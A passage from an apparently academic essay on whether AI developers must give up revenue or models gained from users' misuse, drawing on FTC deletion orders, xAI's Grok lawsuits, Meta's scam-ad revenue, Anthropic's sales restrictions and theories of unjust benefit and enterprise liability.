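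The image service, by contrast, took nothing from anyone by not buying a filter, so its saving is an unjust gain only if it had a duty to install one. If it had that duty, it was at fault, and the victims could claim the $200 million cost of repair instead of the $1.36 million. Saved costs are therefore of little use in a claim based on benefit alone. They are more useful to a regulator setting a fine, which should at least exceed what a company saves by breaking the rules.

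### Deleting the model

When a developer gains training data from misuse, there may be no payment to return. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to destroy what they built with wrongly obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement.

The best-known order concerns Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that Everalbum misled users about when it would apply face recognition to their pictures, and that it kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete those pictures. It also used some customers' photographs to develop face recognition technology that it sold to businesses. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the wrongly kept photographs and any face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures, but it paid no fine. In 2022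 the FTC reached a similar settlement with the company formerly called Weight Watchers, whose app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. The company had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from the data and pay $1.5 million.

With an order of this kind, a court does not have to work out what a photograph contributed to a model, which is usually impossible. But the order can cost a company far more than it gained. If a developer spent $100 million training a model and one picture in 10,000 came from misuse, deleting the model would also destroy the value added by the lawful pictures. Nobody receives anything, so the order is disgorgement only in the sense that the company loses its gain. Deletion may still matter to victims, because a model trained on pictures of someone can sometimes reproduce her likeness.

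The remedy could become important in a proposed class action that a survivor of child sexual abuse brought against xAI in August 2026. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, the plaintiff alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create abusive images and then "recycles those outputs" to train it. If this is true, users' misuse of Grok gave xAI free training material as well as fees and attention.

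Training on abusive images would also make xAI a wrongdoer in its own right, because it would have copied and used them itself. It would be more like Everalbum than like a company that receives a scammer's subscription without knowing about the scam. If the images went into the training data because nobody checked, xAI would have been careless. If it knew what they were, its position would be much worse, since possessing sexual images of children is a serious crime.

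The plaintiffs would need xAI's training records to show which images it used and in which versions of Grok. If they succeeded, a court could order xAI to destroy the images and withdraw every version trained on them. A less drastic order would let xAI return to the last version it had trained without them and start again from there. How much xAI would have to give up would depend mainly on how long ago it began using the images. Later models might also need checking, because developers often train new models on the output of earlier ones.

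Retraining might not make Grok safe, because a model that can depict naked adults may still be able to depict naked children. Deletion would take away what xAI gained from the abusive images, but xAI would still need safeguards to prevent more of them.

A rule that made developers delete everything they had learned from misuse would be too broad. A filter trained on scam messages benefits the developer, but it also protects the people scammers target, so most victims would presumably want the developer to keep it. The rule should apply to models that a developer sells or uses to attract customers, and exempt tools used only to detect abuse.

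### When nobody can find the victims

*Liu* requires the SEC to return disgorged money to investors where it can, but the Court didn't decide what happens to money that can't be returned. The SEC argues that a law Congress passed a few months after *Liu* lets it keep the money for the government. The Court didn't decide either question in *Sripetch*. Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Unanimously Upholds SEC Disgorgement Powers in Sripetch v. SEC* (2026) lists several matters that the decision did not resolve.

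In fraud cases, the SEC can often find investors through brokers' records. The women in fake nude pictures are harder to find, because they may not know the pictures exist and the developer may have only their faces to identify them by. Running face recognition on the pictures would intrude on their privacy again. Even when a victim's name is known, it could easily cost $15 to contact her, confirm who she is and send her the money. For 100,000 people that comes to $1.5 million, more than four times the $360,000 available.

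One solution is to divide the money among the victims who come forward. If 5,000 did, each would receive $72. Some of that money arguably belongs to the other 95,000, but $72 is only a small part of the $2,000 it costs to repair the harm to each victim. Because the developer's gain is so much smaller than the victims' loss, there is little danger of overpaying anyone.

Paying the government would also stop the company from profiting, and it would be cheap. But the victims would receive nothing, and a regulator that kept the money would have a reason to pursue the companies that gained the most instead of those that did the most harm. The company's best argument for keeping the money is that a debt to victims lapses when nobody can find them, as it does in the victim-centred version that Couto describes. Accepting that argument would reward a company for keeping poor records.

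A common fund, as Goodin and Barry suggest, seems better for this kind of misuse. The $360,000 could pay for a service that finds abusive pictures and gets them taken down, which would help women who never learn that the pictures existed. Victims who come forward could have first claim on the fund. It would still be small, but a legislature could let courts pay fines into it. Congress did something similar in 2002, when it allowed the SEC to add penalties to disgorged profits and distribute both to defrauded investors.

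## Keeping the revenue, refusing it, or disowning the user

A company that has earned money from misuse can pay it out without waiting for a court, refuse to take any more, or announce that the user alone is to blame. Companies tend to present all three as taking a stand against abuse. We need to know what is wrong with keeping the money before we can tell whether they amount to disavowal.

### When keeping the money prolongs the wrong

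Butt's reason is that beneficiaries who keep the gain undermine their own condemnation of the wrong. In *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, Barry and Wiens (2014) argue instead that innocent beneficiaries owe the victim something only if keeping the gain sustains the harm, by leaving the victim's claim unmet. If Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, John goes without his car for as long as she keeps it. Men who keep promotions they got through a law firm's discrimination also sustain a harm, although no particular woman had a claim to any particular job.

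Suppose Bill keeps the car he stole from John and gives Susan his own old one. Barry and Wiens think John still has a claim against Susan, because the theft made Bill richer and she received some of his wealth. By the same reasoning, if a scammer steals $20,000 but pays for his chatbot out of his savings, his victim still has a claim against the chatbot's developer.

But Susan received a gift, whereas a developer supplies something in return for its fee. Barry and Wiens exempt people who already had a claim to the money, such as someone Bill already owed. A developer that bills at the end of the month could therefore keep a scammer's fee, because he owed it, while one that sells credits in advance perhaps could not. When customers pay seems a poor reason to treat the two developers differently.

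Once someone else has fully compensated John, Susan owes him nothing, though she may owe whoever paid him. So if a bank reimburses the victim of a romance scam, the developer might owe the bank anything it had owed the victim.

The theory fits fake nude pictures less well, because a developer that keeps the $8 a user paid isn't thereby keeping the picture online. Keeping the money sustains a wrong only if the woman in the picture has a claim to it. She would have one on Bazargan-Forward's account, but whether she does is in dispute. Barry and Wiens accept that their theory leaves some disputes of this kind open. In one of their cases, a company takes over a rival and closes it down to gain market share, but a third company gains the share instead. They think people disagree about whether the third company owes anything because people disagree about what claims the customers and workers had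 in the first place. A developer that wins customers after a competitor's scandal is in much the same position as the third company.

The theory is more helpful about what beneficiaries should do once they know of the wrongdoing. Barry and Wiens imagine a man at the law firm who learns of the discrimination against women just as he hears of his promotion. They think he must turn it down, even if this significantly harms his career and he is sure that another man will then get the job in the same way. If he accepts, he will have to make greater sacrifices for the women later. The same would apply to a developer that learns it is serving a scam ring.

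Someone who has innocently made plans around a gain may owe less, but not if they suspected where it came from. A developer that is still investigating an account it flagged as a probable scam should therefore set that account's fees aside instead of spending them.

The bioethicist Ronald Green gave further reasons in 2002, when he asked whether people who oppose destroying embryos could use embryonic stem cells. He argued that it is generally wrong to benefit from wrongdoing if the wrongdoer is acting as one's agent, if accepting the benefit encourages others to repeat the wrong, or if it makes a wrongful practice seem legitimate. Users are seldom a developer's agents. But scammers who keep their accounts after the developer detects them are likely to keep scamming, and a company that openly sells a feature it knows people are abusing, as xAI did with the Grok paywall, can make the abuse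 look acceptable.

These arguments suggest judging a company's disavowal by whether it stops inviting the misuse, stops earning from it, and is willing to lose money to do so. The loss matters only as evidence, since a company that never earned anything from a misuse can disavow it without losing money. A company that gives up only revenue it won't miss hasn't shown that it objects to the misuse more than it wants the money.

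### Meta's revenue from scam advertisements

Nobody outside xAI knows how much it earned from abusive images, but Meta estimated what it earned from other people's wrongdoing. Although Meta's case concerns advertising rather than the misuse of an AI model, it shows what a company did once it had such an estimate. The documents on Meta come from Reuters investigations of November and December 2025, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces those investigations.

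In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. The total includes advertisements for illegal casinos and banned medical products, so not all of it came from fraud. Advertisements that showed clear signs of being scams brought in about $7 billion a year. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had since found that the true figure was lower, but he wouldn't disclose it. He also said that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

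According to a document from February 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not to take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. An earlier document put Meta's income from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months. If the limit was firm, the team could have given up less than 4% of that income, and even less in practice, because the fees of any honest advertisers it blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager in charge wrote "We have specific revenue guardrails", so the staff may well have treated it as one.

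Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged other suspected scammers more in its ad auctions. Suppose these suspects buy 1,000 ads at $10 each, but only 700 when Meta raises the price to $13. Users see 300 fewer suspect ads, while Meta's revenue falls only from $10,000 to $9,100. According to Stone, scam reports fell and revenue declined slightly in tests of the actual policy.

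Like the Grok paywall, the higher price reduced the harm while the company kept earning from the misuse that remained. But a high price deters scammers whoever gets the money. In the invented example, Meta could have charged $13 and put the whole $9,100, or at least the $2,100 it collected by raising the price, into a fund for people who lost money to scams.

The 95% threshold is more defensible than it sounds, because Meta would wrong honest businesses by banning them. If Meta is 90% certain that each of ten advertisers is a fraud, and its estimates are accurate, banning them all would stop nine frauds and one honest company. Goodin and Barry's approach to doubtful gains suggests that if Meta keeps serving the ten, it should at least give up 90% of what they pay. But the nine would still be robbing people. Meta could protect the public better by making all ten prove who they are before it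 runs any more of their advertisements.

Meta's experience in China suggests what stopping would have cost. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion on advertising with Meta in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of this came from banned advertisements. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by the middle of 2025 the share had risen to about 16%. On 2024 revenue, that seven-point increase is worth about $1.3 billion a year. Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But in May 2025, when an employee asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind a batch of banned advertisements, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high".

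Meta did plan to earn less from such advertisements. Its targets were 7.3% of revenue by the end of 2025, 6% a year later and 5.8% in 2027. According to the documents, one reason for going slowly was that a sudden loss of this revenue could upset the company's business projections. The difficulty of detecting fraud might also explain the slow decline, and no company that sells advertising to millions of businesses can get the figure to zero. Meta had stopped some of the fraud and accepted some cost, but how much more it would stop depended on the cost. After the November story, two US senators urged the SEC and the FTC to investigate.

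### Anthropic's sales restriction

Anthropic gave up a class of customers. Its terms already excluded China and some other places, but Chinese-owned companies were getting access through subsidiaries elsewhere. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that Anthropic would also refuse any business more than half owned by companies based in those places, wherever that business operates. According to The Decoder, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the firms that could lose access.

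Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported an Anthropic executive's estimate that the block would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) put the cost at "several hundred million dollars". Neither figure comes with a time period or a breakdown. Amodei gave his while US defence officials were threatening to label Anthropic a security risk, so he had a reason to stress what it had sacrificed for the country. Lost revenue also overstates the sacrifice. If $300 million of sales would have required $180 million of computing, Anthropic gave up $120 million, or less if it sold the spare computing to somebody else. The cost was probably still substantial.

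It is less clear what the lost revenue shows, because Anthropic had other motives for refusing it. Anthropic said that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so their use of Claude could end up helping China's military. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had already argued publicly for technological sanctions on China. Anthropic also said that these customers could use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to build products that compete with American ones. Refusing to sell to customers who might copy its models may leave Anthropic better off despite the lost sales. If Anthropic expected that, the revenue it refused is weak evidence of sacrifice.

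The refusal still has value when its motives are mixed. On Barry and Wiens's theory, the man at the law firm meets his duty by turning the promotion down, even if he also disliked the hours. Motives matter mainly for predicting what a company will do next. A developer that turns away customers because they threaten its business may well keep a lucrative reseller whose users harm only strangers.

The restriction also applied to customers because of who owned them, whether or not they had misused Claude. A Singapore company that used Claude to answer questions about furniture deliveries would lose access if its parent was in Beijing. That may be reasonable as a security policy, since Anthropic can't easily see what happens to the work its customers do. But it means the hundreds of millions of dollars came from Chinese-owned companies in general, most of which may have wronged nobody. Amodei's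 statement also says that Anthropic shut down cyberattacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude. Those attacks are much closer to third-party misuse, though the attackers presumably paid Anthropic very little by comparison.

Refusing future revenue doesn't change what a developer owes for past revenue. Suppose a developer has made a net gain of $2 million from a customer that turns out to be running a fraud. It closes the account and so forgoes another $3 million a year. It can't set the $3 million against the $2 million, because it was never entitled to go on selling to a known fraudster, and the victims are no closer to getting their money back. By stopping, the developer avoids adding to its debt. It also avoids Pasternak's argument that companies that knowingly keep taking such money can owe more than they received.

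### xAI's suit against a user

On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a South Carolina man it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Police had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and tried to turn them into sexual images, against its terms of service (Brittain, 2026, *Musk’s xAI sues Grok user over sexualized ‘deepfakes’*). It says he opened several accounts and wrote misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards (Maruf, 2026, *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*). Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* quotes the company's description of Grok as a "neutral tool, subject to user control".

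If the allegations are true, the man is the main wrongdoer, and nearly every theory of who should pay starts with him. Mike Masnick has long argued that users, not platforms, should be liable for what users do, but he criticises the suit in Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User*, objecting that the complaint leaves out xAI's own part in building and promoting the tool. A company can blame the user and still accept some of the responsibility, but it accepts none if it calls its product neutral.

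xAI wants damages for itself, saying the man exposed it to "significant legal risk and reputational damage". PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that it also wants him to pay its costs of defending itself against any of his victims who sue. It bases this second demand on a clause in its terms under which users agree to cover its losses from any claim related to their use of the service. The clause may not help much if a victim shows that xAI was negligent, because Texas courts generally require a contract to say expressly that one party will pay for the other's negligence.

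Such a claim could leave victims worse off. Suppose a user has $200,000 and owes two victims $150,000 each. If no one else has a claim, each victim can collect $100,000. If the developer also claims $100,000 in legal costs, and everyone is paid in proportion to what they are owed, each victim gets $75,000 and the developer gets $50,000. xAI could avoid this by promising to give the people in the pictures whatever it recovers.

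xAI's other measures are better evidence of disavowal. According to the complaint, in 2026 xAI had suspended 52,222 accounts and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation, leading to at least 244 arrests. Suspending an account ends the fees from it, and an arrest may protect children whom a lawsuit over terms of service would not protect. But the totals come from xAI, and the plaintiffs in the Tennessee case allege that it ignored police requests for evidence about one of the men it had reported.

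xAI has also used its terms against someone who says she was a victim. When the influencer Ashley St. Clair sued over sexualised Grok images of her, the company almost immediately countersued because its terms required her to bring disputes in Texas, according to Fortune (2026). A company may have legitimate reasons for wanting all its cases in one court. But if it enforces the same contract against an alleged abuser and a woman who complains of abuse, it is hard to read either suit as mainly a defence of victims.

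Two weeks after suing the man, xAI asked a federal judge to block a Minnesota law against tools that undress people in pictures. The law sets penalties of up to $500,000 for each use, and xAI said it would have to restrict Grok's image editing when the law took effect. The judge refused to issue an emergency order, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, as Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) explains. xAI's statement about restricting Grok suggests that it could have restricted the feature further and had chosen not to. But the lawsuit isn't good evidence that xAI wants the misuse to continue, because a company can sincerely condemn a wrong and still oppose a badly written law against it. The law apparently covers people who edit pictures of themselves, and the American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which had supported an earlier version, turned against it too.

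### Paying out past revenue

None of these measures sends money to a victim. Meta keeps the higher prices that suspected scammers pay, Anthropic's rule applies to future sales, and xAI is asking for money for itself.

An ordinary refund wouldn't help either. If a developer bans a scam ring and refunds the $6,000 paid for the account, the scammers get the money back. The developer should instead check its records for victims and pay any it can identify, or the banks that have already reimbursed them. If it can't identify any, it could give the money to a common fund.

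A donation of this kind can turn into advertising. If the company publicises its generosity and wins $500,000 of new business, it has profited from the misuse a second time. It could avoid most of this by leaving the donation out of its marketing and reporting the amount, and how it was calculated, where it already reports banned accounts.

Companies may also hesitate to pay because a payment could look like an admission of fault, especially while victims are suing them. This is a real difficulty for a company that may have been at fault, but companies routinely settle lawsuits without admitting fault, and a developer could make a voluntary payment on the same terms. An innocent developer would have less to fear, since owing money under the beneficiary pays principle does not imply wrongdoing.

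## What the cases share: benefit compared with fault and control

Most of the companies known to have gained from misuse also knew something about it or could have stopped some of it, so it is hard to tell whether the gain matters in itself.

### The cases side by side

Several entries below rest on allegations in pending lawsuits. The table includes Meta's scam advertisements for comparison.

| Case | Who did the wrong | What the company gained | What it knew | What it could stop | What others asked of it |
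|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian romance scam | Scammers using ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Fees, amount unknown | Apparently nothing specific before it investigated | Further use of the accounts | No known claim for the fees |
| Biden robocall | A political consultant and the magician he paid | About $1 | Apparently nothing beforehand | Further use of the account | No known claim for the fee |
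| Grok images on X | Users, with xAI publishing the results | Attention, new users, some subscriptions | That users were abusing the tool, by about 8 January | Each request and each post | Return of gains, penalties, damages, a safer product |
| Tennessee app, as first alleged | A man using a reseller's app | Licence fees from the app | Disputed | Images made on its servers | Damages and revenue |
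| Altered versions of Stable Diffusion | Fine-tuners and people who used their files | No fees from this use, perhaps popularity and investment | That people adapt such models to real individuals | Little after release | Damages, in the amended Tennessee suit |
| Studio characters in Midjourney | Users, or Midjourney itself | Subscriptions from people who came for the characters | The studios' complaints | Requests and finished pictures | Filters at first, then damages |
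| Scam advertisements on Meta | Advertisers | About $7 billion a year from the clearest cases | Its own estimates of the revenue | Any advertiser's account | An investigation by US regulators |

Money and control tend to go together in these cases. A company that runs a model on its own computers can charge for each request and can also inspect or refuse it. A company that gives its model away loses both the fee and the control. Companies that charge also often know who their users are, since paying customers leave names and card numbers. Because money, control and knowledge tend to occur together, the real cases can't show which of them creates a duty.

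### Changing only the gain

Invented cases can separate the factors. When two careful developers served the same undetectable fraudster, one for $1,000 and the other on a free trial, it seemed wrong for the first to keep the money once it knew. Now suppose that both developers were careless and should have caught him. His victims lost $50,000 through each model, and he has spent everything. Each developer owes $50,000 because it was at fault. Under Butt's rule, the amount that benefit adds is

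owed because of benefit = net gain or the loss nobody else has made good, whichever is smaller

Once a careless developer has paid its $50,000, no loss remains, so it owes nothing more for having gained $1,000. The careful developers owe nothing for fault, but under the rule the one that gained $1,000 owes up to that amount, while the other owes nothing. On Butt's view, then, benefit affects what a developer owes only when nobody at fault has paid in full.

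Other versions of the principle require more. If a careless developer gained $80,000 from a fraud that cost the victims $50,000, it would still be $30,000 ahead after repairing all the harm. Goodin and Barry would take that surplus too. But such surpluses must be rare, because misusers usually pay developers far less than their victims lose.

A developer can also benefit from misuse it had no control over. Suppose two developers release equally good open-weight models after taking the same reasonable precautions, and a fraudster downloads both. He then sends $1,000 through the first developer's donation page, with a note saying that its model helped him rob people. Neither developer could have stopped him. Even so, the first developer shouldn't spend the money on itself while his victims go unpaid. It had no control over the fraud, but it controls the $1,000, and that is all the control it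 needs to hand the money over. Vicarious liability in copyright law requires more control than that because it can make a company pay for the whole loss.

### Could benefit be redundant?

A sceptic would say we react to the $1,000 only because gains usually indicate something else. On this view, a gain from misuse matters in three ways in real cases, but none of them makes the gain itself a reason to pay.

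A company's gain from a wrong can be evidence that it knew about the wrong, because companies tend to study where their revenue comes from, as Meta did when it estimated its income from scams. But a company that knew and carried on is at fault, and an email could prove its knowledge as well as a payment could. If the company took the money without knowing about the wrong, the payment is misleading evidence of knowledge.

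Profiting from misuse can also give a company a motive to neglect preventing it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, count platforms' financial incentives to allow bad actors among the reasons for rejecting a broad legal shield. Such incentives may justify closer supervision, but fault depends on whether the company was careless, not on whether it had a motive to be. Similarly, a locksmith who sells more locks when burglaries increase is not to blame unless he does something wrong, such as leaving doors open.

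Finally, a gain can help fund compensation. Spier and Van Loo point out that many people who cause harm through platforms are "judgment-proof", meaning they have too little money to be worth suing. The developer may be the only solvent company within reach. However, its money is equally useful to victims whether it came from scammers or investors. Judge Henry Friendly wrote in a 1968 case that being better able to afford damages "is not alone sufficient to justify legal responsibility".

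If the sceptic is right, courts could stop tracing subscriptions and ask directly what the developer knew, what it should have done, and who can pay. That would work well for most of the claims against xAI, which depend mainly on fault.

The objection is harder to sustain when the developer took every reasonable care. Suppose a developer checks its business customers' identities and monitors their accounts, but a scam ring gets through with excellent forged documents. Over a year the ring pays the developer $12,000, of which $4,000 is left after the cost of serving it, and victims lose $2 million. The developer closes the account on the day it discovers the fraud. It didn't know about the fraud before then and wasn't negligent, so the revenue is neither evidence of knowledge nor a temptation that led to neglect. And nobody thinks a rival of the same size should pay the $4,000, though it could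 do so just as easily.

The sceptic might answer that keeping the money after discovering the fraud would be callous, and that callousness is a kind of fault. But this assumes that the developer ought to give up the $4,000, which is the point in dispute. Because the developer gained from the fraud, only it can pay without ending up worse off than if the fraud had never happened.

Even if the developer merely sold the scammers a service at its normal price, it is more like a printer who unknowingly produced their forged documents than like the supermarket where they bought lunch. The scammers would have eaten lunch anyway, so the supermarket gained nothing from the fraud. The printer did gain from it, and it seems right for him to give up his profit on that job too.

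So benefit adds only a little to fault and control. In this example, it gives the victims a claim to 0.2% of what they lost.

### When "general-purpose" is a good excuse

Developers rarely defend such gains directly. More often they say that they supply a neutral tool, as xAI did in its suit against a user. A draft chapter on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy notes that the same issue arises for landlords, phone companies and credit card companies.

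The Cato Institute (2021) compares neutral digital tools to a hammer, which is made for a lawful use but which its buyer can use for something else. It contrasts them with Silk Road, an online market so devoted to illegal trade that in 2014 a judge refused it the protection of Section 230. Grimmelmann and Widder, in *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, find the usual appeal to generality puzzling, because it isn't obvious why a technology's other uses should override the fact that some uses are harmful. They identify six factors that explain when this appeal is persuasive, so they think calling a technology "general-purpose" cannot settle the question by itself.

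The excuse seems strongest when a supplier can't prevent the harmful uses without losing many harmless ones. OpenAI could hardly refuse to write flirtatious messages in Indonesian, since most people who ask for them mean no harm. xAI could have refused to undress strangers in photographs and lost very few legitimate uses. The comparison with a hammer also suits a downloaded model better than one the developer runs itself, because the maker of a hammer or a downloaded model doesn't see how it is used, whereas xAI's own computers produced every picture.

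Even if a tool's many other uses excuse its developer from fault for misuse, they don't justify keeping the profit from that misuse. If 2% of the developer's profit comes from misuse, the other uses are a reason to let it keep only the remaining 98%.

### Paying for an activity's typical losses

Civil law, the tradition that continental Europe inherited from Rome, also connects profit with responsibility through the maxim that the burden belongs where the profit is (*ubi emolumentum, ibi onus*). English and American legislatures adopted a similar idea around 1900, when they made employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault. *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) describes how it then spread through American law as enterprise liability, the view that those who profit from imposing a risk should bear the cost of the resulting accidents.

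*The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) explains the view through the case in which Friendly made his remark about damages. One night in March 1963, a seaman named Lane returned drunk to his Coast Guard ship, which was in a floating dry dock in Brooklyn. For no apparent reason, he turned the wheels that let water into the dock's tanks. The ship slid off its blocks, and both ship and dock partly sank. Lane wasn't trying to serve his employer, and Friendly doubted that making the government pay would prevent such accidents. Friendly held the government liable anyway, because damage by sailors coming back from leave is characteristic of running a ship. If Lane had set fire to the bar where he had been drinking, the government would have owed nothing, since any drunk customer might have done the same.

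Keating's argument for this result depends on scale. A company that fills millions of bottles can predict that some will burst however careful it is. It can insure against the injuries and include the cost in its prices, so that everyone who benefits pays a little and no victim bears a ruinous loss. On this view the company acts unreasonably if it refuses to pay for the injuries, even though running the bottling plant is reasonable.

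Suppose an image service has 10 million customers, and despite good safeguards its users harm 5,000 people a year, at an average cost of $2,000 each. The service could repair all of this harm for $10 million a year, or $1 per customer.

Enterprise liability resembles the beneficiary pays principle but differs from it in three ways. First, the relevant benefit comes from the activity as a whole, so a victim doesn't need to show that the misuse itself brought in any money. The developer that served the fraudster on a free trial would be as liable as the one that charged him $1,000. Second, the company owes the amount the victim lost, not the amount it gained. Third, the company must have created the risk, because Keating bases responsibility on what an enterprise does rather than on what it has. Couto's Jennifer, who got a job because someone else was injured, would therefore owe nothing.

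Enterprise liability would therefore do far more for victims than disgorgement, but it is unclear whether the doctrine covers third-party misuse. Lane was a member of the ship's crew, whereas a scammer doesn't work for OpenAI. Friendly accepted that sailors might do damage intentionally, so the main difficulty is that users are outsiders, not that they act deliberately. In *Enterprise Liability*, Keating (2023) writes of the "harms and wrongs" characteristic of modern activities, which leaves some room to extend the doctrine to misuse by outsiders.

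Friendly's distinction between the dock and the bar would still limit what a developer had to pay for. A tool that can undress anyone in a photograph creates a risk that ordinary life does not, but a chatbot that corrects a scammer's spelling adds little to the risk he would pose with a word processor.

The argument also weakens if a developer has no customers to share the cost, as when a university laboratory gives a model away. Keating notes that liability insurance can sometimes let small, unconnected actors share losses as a large enterprise does, but an insurer would struggle to set a premium for a model that anyone can copy and alter.

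### Sharing responsibility

Several companies often contribute to the same misuse. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) names fault, prevention and benefit as three bases for dividing responsibility among them. In its example, a self-flying drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes, and injures someone on the ground. Nobody was at fault, but the companies that built and operated the drone expected to benefit from it, so they can reasonably share the cost. This is closer to enterprise liability than to the beneficiary pays principle, because the companies gained from flying drones and not from the injury.

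Custers and colleagues hold that all three bases assume some control or influence. The unwanted donation suggests an exception, at least for a duty to give up money. Their requirement is more convincing for a duty to repair harm. They would make each party liable in proportion to its control, and would presume that everyone involved is liable until they prove they had no control. If a court decided that a reseller had 70% of the control over a $10,000 loss and the developer had 30%, the reseller would owe $7,000 and the developer $3,000. The figures would be rough, and Custers and colleagues concede that disputes about shares would be common.

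They also distinguish a duty to report a risk from a duty to solve it. This distinction applies well to a developer that finds abuse in a reseller's app but can't identify the user.

Another of their proposals deals more directly with gains. It would give AI companies a fiduciary duty, the strict duty of loyalty that a lawyer owes a client. A fiduciary may not profit from the position without the client's consent. A developer that owed this duty to the women in its users' pictures couldn't keep fees for fake nudes, even if it had taken every care. However, the proposal is mainly a way to demand more care, and it is hard to see how a company could be loyal to everyone whose photograph a customer might upload.

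In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) thinks that a focus on liability for particular damage is too narrow. She draws on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that everyone who takes part in unjust social processes, or benefits from them, shares a responsibility to change them. Buddeberg applies this to the labelling of training data by badly paid workers, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia. Technology companies and the people who use their products both benefit from this cheap labour.

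For Young, benefiting gives people a reason to join in reform, not a debt to pay off. For misuse, this could mean developers sharing information about scam rings or supporting rules that require their competitors to install filters too. That might prevent more harm than paying a few thousand dollars. But Young's view doesn't settle what a particular company owes a particular victim. Young also assigned some responsibility to victims, because they have the strongest motive for change and know the problem best. This makes sense for workers who can organise a union, but much less sense for a schoolgirl who has just discovered a fake picture of herself.

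### Unequal gains, innocent customers and lost services

A law that charges developers only for what they gain from misuse can seem unfair to those that gain more. Suppose two developers are equally careless, and misuse of each one's system causes $1 million of harm. One gains $300,000 from the misuse and the other gains nothing. Such a law would charge the first $300,000 and the second nothing, despite their equal fault and equal harm, which would be a good reason to reject it. The inequality disappears if both must first repair the harm because they were careless, since each then pays $1 million.

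Equally careful developers may still be treated differently, but only because of luck. The law already tolerates luck with much larger consequences. Keating's *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* cites a 1970 US government study which found that even "good" drivers in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. Most of these drivers hit nobody and owe nothing, while an unlucky driver who makes the same mistake can owe a fortune. A careful developer that gives up its gain from misuse is much better off than that driver, since it ends up where its equally careful competitor already was.

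Customers and investors can object that they did nothing wrong. Disgorgement shouldn't raise prices much, because it takes only money that the company would not have had without the misuse. Repair may well raise them, and Keating thinks it is fair for customers to contribute. He cites a 1964 Iowa case in which a city left its water mains uninspected until they burst. The court made the city pay for the damage and expected it to pass the cost on to water users, because they had benefited from the savings on inspection. Similarly, people who subscribe to an AI service without proper filters may be paying less at the expense of the victims of its misuse.

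This argument doesn't justify charging every customer. Keating opposes spreading losses across unrelated activities, so a developer should recover the cost of fake nudes from people who use its image tools, not from those who use its models to write software. The case of investors is harder to settle. If misuse inflated a company's share price, the shareholders who sold at the inflated price have kept the gain, and a later payment would fall on the people who bought from them. That is unfair to the buyers, but the same thing happens whenever a company turns out to have an old debt, and the victims are even less responsible for the misuse than the buyers are.

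Companies might also withdraw useful services. The R Street Institute's *10 Favorite Tools the Blumenthal-Hawley AI Bill Would Destroy* warns that Google would be liable for tax fraud if someone used its Gemini model to correct the arithmetic in a fraudulent return. That seems exaggerated. The bill would have removed Section 230's protection from claims about generative AI, but fraud ordinarily requires knowledge or intent, which Google would lack.

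The worry about smaller developers is more serious. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could make them. The National Taxpayers Union's *Liability for User Generated Content Online*, an advocacy paper, likewise argues that large companies can absorb legal costs that would put small ones out of business. Spier and Van Loo doubt that such fears justify immunity, partly because platforms can now use automated monitoring to prevent many harms. But a two-person company may not be able to afford monitoring as good as Google's, and lawyers' fees could ruin it even if it won every case.

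A duty limited to net gain should drive out very few services, because a developer that pays it still keeps all its profit from honest customers. The main danger is the cost of calculating the gain. Spending $2,000 on accountants to recover $40 would make no sense, so a law could exempt small gains or let developers estimate them from a sample of accounts.

Repairing all the harm is a heavier burden, and it could put some services out of business. The hypothetical image service that attracted 400,000 subscribers by digitally undressing people caused $200 million of damage. That is $500 for each new subscriber, who paid only $96 a year. If the company had to repair that harm, it would need to block the misuse or close. Closing would inconvenience people who used the service to make birthday cards, but they could use another tool that blocks this misuse.
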